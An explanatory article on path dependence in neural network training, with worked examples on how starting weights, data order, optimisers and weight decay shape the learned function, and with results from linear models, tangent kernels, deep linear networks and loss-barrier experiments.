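# Path dependence in neural network training: how starting weights and the order of experience shape what a network learns

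## What does it mean for training to follow a path through weight space?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from some initial setting of the weights, usually a random one, and changes them a little at a time so that the network's outputs on a set of examples come closer to the right ones. Many different settings fit the same examples about equally well. The one a training run reaches might depend only on the examples, or it might also depend on the starting weights, the order of the examples and chance events during training. Researchers call the second case path dependence.

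Weight space has one axis for each weight in the network, so each complete setting of the weights is a single point. Every small change to the weights during training moves the network to a nearby point. A training run therefore traces a path, called the training trajectory, from the starting weights (the initialisation) to the final ones. If path dependence is weak, the path taken makes little difference, but if it is strong, knowing the data set and the network's design isn't enough to predict how the trained network will behave on untested inputs.

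### One update by hand

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input by its own weight and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't. The output is a weighted sum of what the two neurons pass on:

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

Suppose training starts at w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 0.8, and uses a single example, in which the right answer for x = 2 is 3. The first neuron passes on 2 and the second passes on 0, so the network's output is 1. The loss measures how wrong the output is. Here it is half the squared error, ½(1 − 3)² = 2.

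The gradient contains one slope for each weight, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The slope for v₁ is the error times the first neuron's activation, −2 × 2 = −4. The slope for w₁ is the error times v₁ times the input, −2 × 0.5 × 2 = −2. The second neuron is inactive on this input, so both its slopes are zero. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its slope times the learning rate, which is 0.1 here.

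| Weight | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1.0 | −2 | 1.2 |
| v₁ | 0.5 | −4 | 0.9 |
| w₂ | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| v₂ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The new output is 0.9 × 1.2 × 2 = 2.16, and the loss falls to 0.35. A second step brings the output to 2.98. Full-size training works the same way, with some additions. Each step averages the gradient over a batch, a small sample of the examples. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may also use momentum, which carries part of its earlier movement into each new step. Many optimisers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

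Training on x = 2 never changes the silent neuron's weights, w₂ and v₂, so the network's output at x = −2 stays at 1.6 however long training runs. If v₂ had started at −0.8, that output would be −1.6, and the network would fit the data equally well. With weight decay of 1% per step, however, the output of 1.6 shrinks to about 0.21 after 100 steps. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) gives the general rule that if two weights start apart but receive identical adjustments, a decay of λ per step multiplies the gap between them by (1 − λ) each time. Two networks with different weights usually don't receive identical adjustments, because their gradients differ.

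### The past acts through the present state

Write θ(t) for all the weights after t steps. Every update then has the form

θ(t+1) = T(θ(t), batch t),

where T is the update rule, and a training run is T applied over and over. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, describe training in this way, with one more input at each step for everything random. If two runs share all of that randomness, batches included, only a difference in their starting weights can make them end differently.

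T takes the current weights as input, not the history that produced them. Step 1,000 can affect step 50,000 only through the state it leaves behind. That state includes slightly more than the weights θ. An optimiser with momentum stores a running sum of past gradients, the Adam optimiser stores running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and a learning rate schedule needs a step count. If two runs reach the same weights and stored state, and then receive the same batches and noise, they are identical from there on, regardless of how they got there. The path therefore matters only if different paths lead to different weights or stored state.

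Training paths separate easily because changing the order of updates can change the result. Suppose the small network gets a second example, with right answer 1 for x = 1. One step on the old example followed by one on the new gives an output of 1.06 at x = 1, while the reverse order gives 1.15. In this case, more training on both examples, with small enough steps, would close the gap, because on positive inputs the output depends on the weights only through the product of w₁ and v₁, which the data determine. The individual weights could still end up different.

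### Same function, different weights

Path dependence in the weights is therefore close to guaranteed, and it is not very interesting by itself. Swap the two hidden neurons of the small network, so that (w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂) goes from (1, −1, 0.5, 0.8) to (−1, 1, 0.8, 0.5). The point in weight space has moved by about 2.9, and every output is exactly what it was, because a sum is the same in either order. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. Distance in weight space is a poor guide to difference in function, and so are averages: the midpoint between the two versions, (0, 0, 0.65, 0.65), outputs zero for every input. (A rise in loss on the straight line between two networks is a loss barrier, and matching up the neurons first can lower it.)

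Doubling w₁ and halving v₁ also leaves every output unchanged, but it changes the next update. From w₁ = 2 and v₁ = 0.25, the same step on the same example leads to an output of 4.41, compared with 2.16 for the original network. Unlike a swapped network, which follows a mirror image of the original path throughout training, a rescaled network can start with the same function as the original and compute a different one after training on the same example.

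In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) showed that a network's weights can keep a visible trace of their starting values with little effect on its loss. They stamped the letter "a" into the starting weights between two hidden layers by setting every weight outside the letter to zero, then trained the network to classify handwritten symbols. With 512 neurons in each hidden layer, the letter was still legible after 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The network reached about the same loss whichever shape they stamped, or with no stamp at all. They compared only the loss, so the networks may still have differed in which symbols they got wrong.

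A useful definition of path dependence has to be about the function a trained network computes, meaning its mapping from inputs to outputs, both on inputs it has seen and on others. Path dependence is the degree to which this function changes when the data set stays the same but the starting weights, the data order or the training noise changes. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, uses a looser definition that includes any detail of the training process, and it covers internal representations as well as behaviour. A commenter there pointed out that clear differences between runs are enough to establish path dependence, while ruling it out would take evidence that two networks are equivalent on practically all inputs. The same commenter expected some training processes to be highly path-dependent and others not, so path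 dependence has to be measured for each set-up.

### What two networks can have in common

Two trained networks can "know" the same things in at least three senses. They may give the same answers on inputs like those in the training set. They may give the same answers on unfamiliar inputs, where the small network's two starts led to different answers, 1.6 and −1.6. Or they may reach their answers in the same way, with internal activations that group and separate inputs alike.

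Agreement in one of these senses doesn't guarantee agreement in another. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations, and that similar outputs may only mean that the test inputs were easy. But if the outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer explains the whole difference.

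The simplest measure is prediction disagreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 14-layer image classifiers to about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Pairs that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on an average of 10.7% of the 10,000 test images, despite being equally accurate. They could have disagreed on up to about 20% if they had never erred on the same image, so their errors overlapped a good deal.

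Disagreement depends only on each network's top answer. KL divergence compares the probabilities two networks give to every possible answer. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all answers i of P(i) · ln(P(i)/Q(i)), and it is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose one network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. Both answer "cat", so they don't disagree, but the divergence of the first from the second is 0.23. The divergence of the second from the first is 0.31, so any reported figure needs to include the direction.

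For internal representations a common choice is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of networks. Feed both networks the same inputs. For each network, tabulate how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA scores how well the two tables line up, from 0 to 1. In the linear version, X and Y hold the activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, each column shifted to average zero, and

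CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score ignores the order of the neurons, any rotation of the activations and any uniform change of scale. The small network and its swapped twin therefore score exactly 1. The rescaled version can score less, because doubling one neuron's activations is not a uniform change, even though it computes the same function. A CKA below 1 is not yet evidence that two networks behave differently.

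### What can vary while the data set stays fixed

Two runs with the same data set and network design can still differ in their starting weights, data order, noise and learning rule. Noise here means random changes to the examples, random operations inside the network such as dropout (which switches off some neurons at each step), and tiny discrepancies in the hardware's arithmetic. A seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually determines both the starting weights and the data order, so changing it generally changes several things at once.

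Summers and Dinneen varied each source separately, training 100 networks for each. Disagreement between networks was 10.7% for the starting weights, 10.6% for the data order, 10.7% for random alterations to the images and 10.5% for the low-level arithmetic alone. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent produced roughly as much variation in performance. At least in networks like these, the sources have effects of almost the same size, because training amplifies any difference between runs.

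Changing the learning rule replaces T itself. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser affects which solution training reaches as well as how fast it gets there. In one demonstration, a small network learned three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence. Starting from the same weights, the network forgot less of the earlier tasks when trained with the optimiser Shampoo than with two more common optimisers, and its representations occupied fewer dimensions. Shampoo's updates take some account of how weights interact. They present this as closer to a thought experiment than a proof. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports a related result for financial forecasting, where different optimisers reached nearly the same error but produced functions that disagreed substantially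 on held-out data. Because an engineer chooses the optimiser and can record the choice, its effect should be treated separately from path dependence under a fixed rule.

### Kolen and Pollack's maps of starting weights

The question is older than deep learning. In the late 1980s, researchers had found that backpropagation, which computes the gradient layer by layer, worked well in practice, and an influential claim was that it rarely got stuck in poor solutions. In *Backpropagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack (1990) tested how much of that success depended on the starting weights. Their network had two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and a total of nine weights. It was trained on exclusive-or, a task in which the network should answer yes only when exactly one of the two inputs is on.

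They first drew starting weights at random between −ρ and ρ, and varied ρ from 0.1 to 10 along with the learning rate and momentum. Failures were rare only for ρ up to about 0.5. With ρ between 2 and 4, from 5 to 50% of the networks had still not learned the task after 50,000 passes through its four examples.

Kolen and Pollack then replaced random starting weights with a grid. They held seven weights fixed, varied the other two from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and trained from each of the 40,000 grid points, shading each point by how long learning took. For an even simpler task, logical "or", they also sorted the trained networks by the pattern of plus and minus signs among the nine weights. They found 37 of the 512 possible patterns, and the borders between them looked like fractals as they zoomed in, down to a grid spacing of 0.000016. Two starting points, however close together, could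 lead to quite different final weights. They attributed this to the existence of many solutions, the nonlinearity of the process and the finite size of the training steps. Those training steps were large, with learning rates of about 3 in the exclusive-or maps, and they made no claim about what happens as the step size approaches zero.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that whether this counts as sensitivity to initial conditions depends on what one takes to be a small change and a significant difference. It also argues that the distribution the starting weights are drawn from matters more than their precise values. Kolen and Pollack's first experiment is consistent with the second claim, since the range ρ accounted for much of the difference in whether training succeeded. But their sign maps show that the precise values did affect which solution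 a network reached.

The maps don't show that the networks learned different functions. Kolen and Pollack used sign patterns as an approximation because the true classes of equivalent networks are very hard to work out. Swapping two hidden neurons can change the pattern, and some of the 37 patterns came from networks that had not finished learning. "Or" has only four possible inputs, all in the training set, so every network that learned the task gives the same four answers.

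## When do the starting weights fix the solution, in cases that can be solved exactly?

Kolen and Pollack had to train a network from every point on their grid, because no formula gives the endpoint of training for a network like theirs. Some simpler models do have such a formula, and it separates the influence of the data from that of the starting weights. The simplest is linear regression with more weights than examples.

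### More weights than examples

A linear model multiplies each number in the input by its own weight and adds up the results. Put the n training inputs in a table X, with one row per example and one column for each of the d weights, and put the right answers in a list y. The model's outputs on the training set are then Xw, and half the sum of the squared errors has the gradient

Xᵀ(Xw − y).

The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. Each step of gradient descent therefore only adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so it never changes any part of the starting weights w₀ that is at right angles to all the training inputs.

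The errors themselves follow a simple rule. One step with learning rate η turns the list of errors r = Xw − y into (I − ηXXᵀ)r, where I is the identity matrix. If no training input is a combination of the others and η is small enough, the errors shrink geometrically to zero. The steps then add up to a geometric series, and the weights end at

w∞ = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀),

where X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of X. In words, training adds to the start the smallest correction that fits the data. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, describe the endpoint as the perfect fit closest to the starting point, and they show that gradient descent takes a nearly direct route to it.

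A linear model with two weights is trained on one example, the input (1,1) with target 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it. If the weights start at (0,0), the output is 0, which is 2 too low, so training adds 1 to each weight and ends at (1,1). If they start at (3,0), the output is 3, which is 1 too high, so training subtracts 0.5 from each weight and ends at (2.5, −0.5). Both trained models fit the example perfectly, but on the new input (1,0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.5. Further training on the same example will not bring them together. Adding a second example, (1,−1) with target 0, will, because it forces the two weights to be equal, so both runs end at (1,1).

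*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) points out that varying the starting weights can produce every linear model that fits the data. The order of the examples, however, has no lasting effect here. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) shows that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here takes one example at a time, also ends at the perfect fit closest to the start, provided its steps are small enough. In the image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained, data order mattered as much as starting weights, so part of those networks' path dependence must come from something that a linear model lacks.

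### How much of the start survives

If the n training inputs point in uniformly random directions, they span n of the d dimensions. Training doesn't change the part of the starting weights w₀ that lies in the other d − n dimensions. On average, that part accounts for a fraction 1 − n/d of the squared length of w₀. With 1,000 weights, the fraction is 90% for 100 examples, 10% for 900 and zero for 1,000.

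The same fraction applies to the learned function if the test inputs are spread out in the same way. The average squared gap between two models' predictions is then proportional to the squared distance between their weights, so two runs on 100 examples keep 90% of their initial squared disagreement. Real data usually vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes the disagreement on ordinary test inputs smaller. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that the starting weights can affect predictions only for inputs that are not combinations of the training inputs, such as (1,0) in the example.

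Weight decay can remove the dependence on the starting weights. Suppose that each step follows the gradient at a learning rate of 0.1 and also shrinks every weight by 1%. The start (3,0) is the sum of (1.5, 1.5), which the training example can correct, and (1.5, −1.5), which only the decay affects. The second part fades as the silent neuron's weights did in the previous section, to 37% of its original size after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. Both runs converge to about (0.95, 0.95), which gives 0.95 on the new input and 1.90 instead of 2 on the old one. The textbook proves that with any positive amount of decay, and small enough steps, the endpoint of a linear model doesn't depend on the start. With less decay, this common endpoint is closer to the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, but the runs take longer to reach it. With decay of 0.01% per step, the second part would still have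 95% of its original size after 500 steps.

A penalty can also preserve the influence of the starting weights. In *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) analyse a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero. With the same strength of pull as above, starting at (0,0) again gives an answer of 0.95 on the new input, while starting at (3,0) gives 2.52.

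### The start as a draw from a prior

Bayesian statistics begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. Conditioning on the data turns the prior into a posterior. In noiseless linear regression, gradient descent from random starting weights carries out this conditioning exactly.

If each starting weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the prior is the same distribution, then the model's answer on the input (1,0) has mean 0 and variance 1 before training. The example (1,1) with target 2 fixes the sum of the two weights but carries no information about their difference. The sum and the difference are independent under this prior, so the posterior for the difference is the same as the prior. In each run, gradient descent corrects the sum and leaves the difference unchanged. Over many runs, the answer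 on (1,0) therefore has mean 1 and variance ½, matching the posterior. After the second example, the variance across runs and the posterior variance are both zero. The starting weights and the prior lose their influence together, one direction at a time, as the data determine the weights in each direction.

Alexander Matthews, Jiri Hron and colleagues named this method "sample-then-optimize" in a 2017 paper for the workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits the idea to earlier work by Papandreou and Yuille (2010). The method is attractive because optimising often takes less computation than computing a posterior directly. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that it is equivalent to pathwise conditioning, which takes a draw from the prior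 and adds a correction that makes it a draw from the posterior.

If the targets contain noise, plain gradient descent no longer gives posterior draws. According to *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020), each run then needs its own random noise added to the targets and a penalty that pulls the weights towards that run's random start. Ordinary weight decay pulls every run towards zero instead, so all runs end at the same point, which is the posterior mean if the decay has the matching strength. Agreement between seeds would then look like certainty even if the posterior were wide.

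### Where the comparison with priors stops

Two classical theorems explain why Bayesians often worry little about their priors, though these theorems may not carry over to starting weights. The first, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, concerns a model with a fixed number of parameters and a growing amount of independent data. If the model is correct and smooth, and different parameter values predict different data, then any prior with positive density around the true value eventually leads to nearly the same posterior, a narrow normal distribution around the best-fitting value.

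Regression with more weights than examples fails these conditions because many settings of the weights predict the training data equally well. The share of the starting weights that survives training depends on n/d, the ratio of examples to weights, so multiplying both by ten leaves that share unchanged. Neural networks also fail the conditions because different weights can compute the same function, as the swapped neurons in the previous section show.

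A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins (1962) avoids that problem because it is about predictions. If two observers see the same growing sequence of events, and their priors agree about which events have probability zero, then with probability one the probabilities they give to everything still to come will converge. The theorem compares priors, but a training run starts from a single point, so the analogue of a prior is the initialisation scheme, the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. Where sample-then-optimize holds, the theorem would apply to the pooled predictions of many runs under one scheme and many under another. Each individual run is a single draw from the posterior, so two runs agree only once the posterior has become narrow.

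Both theorems also apply only when training uses new data. Repeating the same examples a thousand times gives the linear model no information beyond the first pass, which is why the runs from (0,0) and (3,0) never reached the same weights.

### From linear models to very wide networks

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but close to its starting point it nearly is. For a small change in the weights,

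f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f(x, θ₀) lists how fast the output on input x changes with each weight. Treat that list as the input to a linear model and the algebra of the last few pages carries over. The new quantity it needs is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x′, θ₀).

The kernel measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output on x. In the small network of the previous section, with the weights in the order w₁, v₁, w₂, v₂, the list of slopes is (1, 2, 0, 0) at x = 2 and (0, 0, −1.6, 2) at x = −2. The kernel between the two inputs is therefore zero, which is why training on x = 2 did not change the output of 1.6 at x = −2.

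If the network kept these slopes throughout training, it would end at

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the function the network computes before training. The formula has the same structure as the one for linear regression: the starting function plus a correction. As the hidden layers grow wider, with suitable scaling, the approximation becomes exact. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that for a network of width n the gap between the real and the linearised network shrinks roughly as 1/√n, with or without a pull towards the start. The total distance the weights travel stays bounded while their number grows, so a typical single weight hardly moves.

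At infinite width, the kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the network's design and the variances of its starting weights, so it is the same for every seed. But f₀ still differs from seed to seed, and the difference remains after training on inputs where the training data do not determine the output. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues remove this difference by shifting the network's output so that training begins at a function the user chooses. A single wide network then converges to the same function from any random start.

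Even in the infinite-width limit, ordinary training does not produce a draw from a Bayesian posterior. He and colleagues explain that the covariance of the network's random initial outputs matches only the last layer's contribution to the kernel, while training moves all the layers and the kernel includes contributions from all of them. The initial outputs therefore have too little variance for the correction that training applies to them. If only the last layer is trained, the two match and the trained network is an exact draw from the noiseless posterior, but the earlier layers remain random. To make the draw exact when all the layers are trained, He and colleagues propose adding a fixed random function to each network to supply the missing variance. Whether practical networks nevertheless resemble posterior samples is a separate, empirical question.

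Networks of finite width can also satisfy an approximate version of the closest-fit rule. Suppose that near the starting weights the slopes change little, and the ratio of the size of a change in the training outputs to the size of the weight change that causes it lies between α and β. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that gradient descent then reaches a perfect fit at most 4β/α times as far from the start as the nearest one. When α is much smaller than β, this bound is loose and allows many different endpoints.

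### A quantity that training conserves

The approximation breaks down when the weights move far enough to change the slopes. The smallest model in which this happens has two weights in a row, so that an input x produces the output abx. With one example, x = 1 and target 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². Under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, the weights obey

da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a.

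Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b makes their right-hand sides equal, so a² − b² stays constant during training. This constant and the condition ab = 1 determine the endpoint. Starting at (2, 0) gives a² − b² = 4, so training ends where a² − 1/a² = 4, near (2.06, 0.49). Starting at (0.1, 0.1) gives a² − b² = 0, so training ends at (1, 1). The two trained networks compute the same function with different weights, and anyone who knows the endpoint can calculate the starting value of a² − b².

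The signs of the starting weights also matter. Training from (−0.1, −0.1) ends at (−1, −1), which again gives the same function. Training from (0.1, −0.1) moves the weights towards (0, 0), where both slopes are zero, so the network never learns the example.

The conservation law holds only for gradient flow. With gradient descent steps of size η, each update multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g², where g = 2(ab − 1). From (2,0) with η = 0.1, a² − b² falls from 4 to 3.84 in the first step and settles near 3.83, because g goes to zero as the network fits the example. The endpoint is about (2.02, 0.50), which is a little more balanced than the one gradient flow reaches. It is also a little flatter, meaning that the loss rises more slowly around it, because the curvature there grows with a² + b². More generally, Beneventano and Woodworth (2025) show that gradient descent converges to flatter minima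 than gradient flow in shallow linear networks.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-weight model to compare how training rules can erase the influence of the starting weights. Weight decay of strength λ makes a² − b² shrink as e^(−2λt). Choosing batches at random also erodes a² − b², by an amount that grows with η² times the number of steps, divided by the batch size. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately, generally break the conservation of a² − b² at first order in η, and so much faster.

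A training rule that breaks the conservation law can still preserve the influence of the starting weights. An extreme adaptive rule moves every weight at the same speed and uses the gradient only to decide whether each weight rises or falls. From (2,0), in the limit of small steps, both weights grow by equal amounts until their product is 1, at (2.41, 0.41). The quantity a² − b² has risen from 4 to 5.66, but this rule conserves a − b, which is still 2, so the start is as easy to read from the endpoint as before. Adam's running averages and the noise from batches make practical training messier than this, so how fast it erases the start has to be measured.

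### Lazy and rich training

In the two-weight model, the tangent kernel at x = 1 is a² + b². During training it grows from 0.02 to 2 when the weights start at (0.1, 0.1), from 4 to 4.47 when they start at (2, 0), and from 100 to only 100.02 when they start at (10, 0). In the last case a moves by only 0.0005, and almost all the change is in b. Researchers call this kind of training lazy. The network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, so the theory of the tangent kernel applies. Small starting weights produce the rich regime, in which training changes the features themselves.

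With a single input the two regimes lead to the same function. Two inputs are enough to pull them apart. Let the output be a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and train on one example, the input (2,1) with target 2. Start with a₁ = a₂ = α and b₁ = b₂ = 0. The network then answers 0 to everything before training, whatever the value of α. Solving the gradient flow gives

aᵢbᵢ = (α²/2) · sinh(2xᵢs),

where s is the accumulated error, which grows until the example fits. The function sinh is almost a straight line near zero and grows exponentially further out. A large α needs only a small s, so the two products grow in proportion to their inputs. A small α needs a large s, and the exponential gives the larger input an overwhelming lead.

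| Scale of the start, α | Final a₁b₁ | Final a₂b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.005 |

All four networks began as the same function, were trained on the same example and fit it perfectly, yet their outputs on the new input (0,1) range from 0.40 to 0.005. Large starting weights lead to the fit with the smallest sum of squares, (0.8, 0.4), the same fit that linear regression from zero would give. Small starting weights lead towards the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, (1,0), which ignores the second input. Small starting weights have the right bias if the true rule uses only one input, but large ones may do better if it uses both.

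Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out this transition in full for a family of simple linear networks of any depth and found that network width also affects it. In an earlier version, Woodworth and colleagues (2019) credit the original observation to Chizat and Bach (2018) and also demonstrate the transition in nonlinear networks with several layers. The result makes "the influence of the start" harder to define. In a lazy network, it is the influence of the random function f₀, but in the table f₀ is always zero, and the scale of the weights, which engineers set routinely, determines which solution the network reaches.

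Small starting weights can also erase the random differences between neurons. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training*, trained a network of 50 hidden neurons on 80 points from a five-dimensional function, with starting weights of typical size 0.005. The neurons' input weights began in random directions, but by epoch 100 they had lined up in two opposite directions along a single line, so the network behaved like one with very few neurons. With other activation functions (the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies), the neurons settled on two or three lines, and the paper's theory predicts the number of lines in the cases it could analyse. Each neuron's random starting direction, which would have survived in a lazy network, was lost before the network had learned much. The theory covers only this early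 phase, defined in practice as the time before the loss falls to 70% of its initial value, so it leaves open which function such a network eventually reaches.

In very wide two-layer networks, the regimes differ in how far the input weights move relative to their starting size. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, this relative change goes to zero in the lazy or linear regime, stays moderate in an intermediate regime and grows without limit in the condensed regime. Different layers of the same network can fall into different regimes.

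Networks of ordinary size tend to leave the lazy regime during training. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) trained 15 small networks, with 32 to 128 hidden neurons, to reproduce a sine curve and recorded every change in their weights. He then tried to reconstruct the networks' outputs from those changes. When he calculated the effect of each change at the weights where it occurred, ten directions of movement were enough for a nearly perfect reconstruction after 20,000 epochs. The reconstruction got steadily worse as training continued if he used effects calculated at the starting weights instead. A linearised network trained separately still predicted the curve fairly well, so leaving the lazy regime doesn't always lead to a very different function.

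### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinearity between them. With two layers, the output is W₂W₁x. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the gradient for each layer depends on the other layer's weights. Gradient flow again conserves an imbalance, which is now the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂.

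Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) found a class of starts from which the whole course of training has an exact solution. The inputs must be uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting layers must line up with the directions in which inputs and targets vary together. The network then splits into independent copies of the two-weight model, one for each direction. If s is the strength of a direction in the data, p = ab is what the network has learned of it so far, and the loss is ½(p − s)², then

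dp/dt = (s − p) · √(D² + 4p²), where D = a² − b².

For a small balanced start (D = 0), p follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau, a rapid rise and a levelling off. If two directions of strength 3 and 1 both start at p = 0.001, the network is halfway through learning the strong one at time 1.33 and the weak one at 3.45. If both start at 0.000001, the times become 2.49 and 6.91. With a large imbalance (D = 10) and p = 0 at the start, there is no plateau, and both directions reach the halfway point at about the same time, 0.07.

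All these runs end with the same function. Here the starting weights determine when the network learns each direction, and they affect the result only if training stops early. At time 2, the network that started at 0.001 has learned 98% of the strong direction and 5% of the weak one. The network that started at 0.000001 has learned 5% of the strong direction and almost nothing of the weak one.

Later work relaxed the conditions on the starting weights. Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022) solved the case of two balanced layers that already compute some other function, so one can follow exactly how earlier knowledge shapes new learning. Dominé and colleagues (2025) allowed an equal imbalance in all hidden directions, which gave exact solutions from the lazy regime to the rich one. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) treated random starting weights, with the width and depth of the network as variables.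 Das and colleagues proved their statements about finite steps, weight decay and adaptive optimisers for deep linear networks as well as for the two-weight model.

In linear regression, gradient descent doesn't change the weights' response to directions that the training inputs lack. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) calls it a kind of regularisation that gradient descent at least doesn't increase this component, which is "not 'seen' by the data". In a deeper network, W₁ also keeps its starting response to these directions, because its gradient is built from the training inputs. But the second layer multiplies that response and changes during training, so training can increase its effect on the output.

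A network with two inputs and one hidden neuron outputs b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂). It starts with a = (0.2, 0) and b = 0.1 and trains on the earlier example, (1,1) with target 2. Before training, the difference between a₁ and a₂ contributes 0.01 to the output on (1,0). Gradient flow doesn't change this random initial difference, and the output on the training example doesn't depend on it. But training raises b to 1.19, so the contribution grows nearly twelvefold, to 0.12. The network then outputs 1.12 on (1,0), whereas a start of almost zero would give 1. If all the starting weights are ten times smaller, the final contribution is only 0.012.

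## When during training is the outcome settled?

Unlike the models in the previous section, ordinary image classifiers and language models have no formula linking the endpoint of training to the starting weights. Researchers can instead pause a training run, copy the network, train the copies under slightly different conditions and compare the results. If the copies end in the same place despite these differences, the outcome was already settled when they separated. Most of these experiments use the loss barrier to decide whether the copies ended in the same place.

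### Barriers and basins

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two trained networks with the same design, and let L(θ) be the loss at weights θ. As α goes from 0 to 1, the weights αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B move along the straight line from the second network to the first. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on that line:

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

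The two subtracted terms account for any difference in loss between the two networks. Some researchers subtract the average of the two losses instead, which gives the same result when the losses are equal. Two networks share a basin, or are "linearly mode connected", if the barrier is close to zero.

In the two-weight model with output ab and loss (ab − 1)², the trained networks (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function. Halfway between them the weights are (0, 0), the output is 0 and the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. Between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) the barrier is only 0.016, because both networks lie on the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero, and the straight line between them stays close to that curve. Large networks have low-loss curves too. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) cites several earlier papers that found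 curved paths of constant error or loss between image classifiers trained from different random starts. A barrier on the straight line between two networks therefore doesn't rule out a curved low-loss path between them.

A zero barrier also doesn't prove that two networks compute the same function. The barrier between the linear models (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) from the previous section is zero because every model on the line between them fits the training example, yet the two give different answers on a new input. Evidence from barriers therefore needs to be checked against the networks' outputs.

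### Copies that receive different noise

Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations to the images. They measured the classification error at 30 points on the straight line between the copies' final weights, and treated a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. They repeated this for many values of k to find when these random differences stopped affecting which basin a network reached.

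When the copies separated at the start of training, only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, passed the test. For the larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies started from identical weights. Every network eventually became stable, most of them early in training.

| Network | Images | Share of training after which copies share a basin |
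|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (digits) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made late might stay together only because they have little training left to separate. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training every pair of copies for the full length, with the learning rate schedule restarted, and found the same barriers. The figures for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, are less firm because they rely on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any point the researchers tried.

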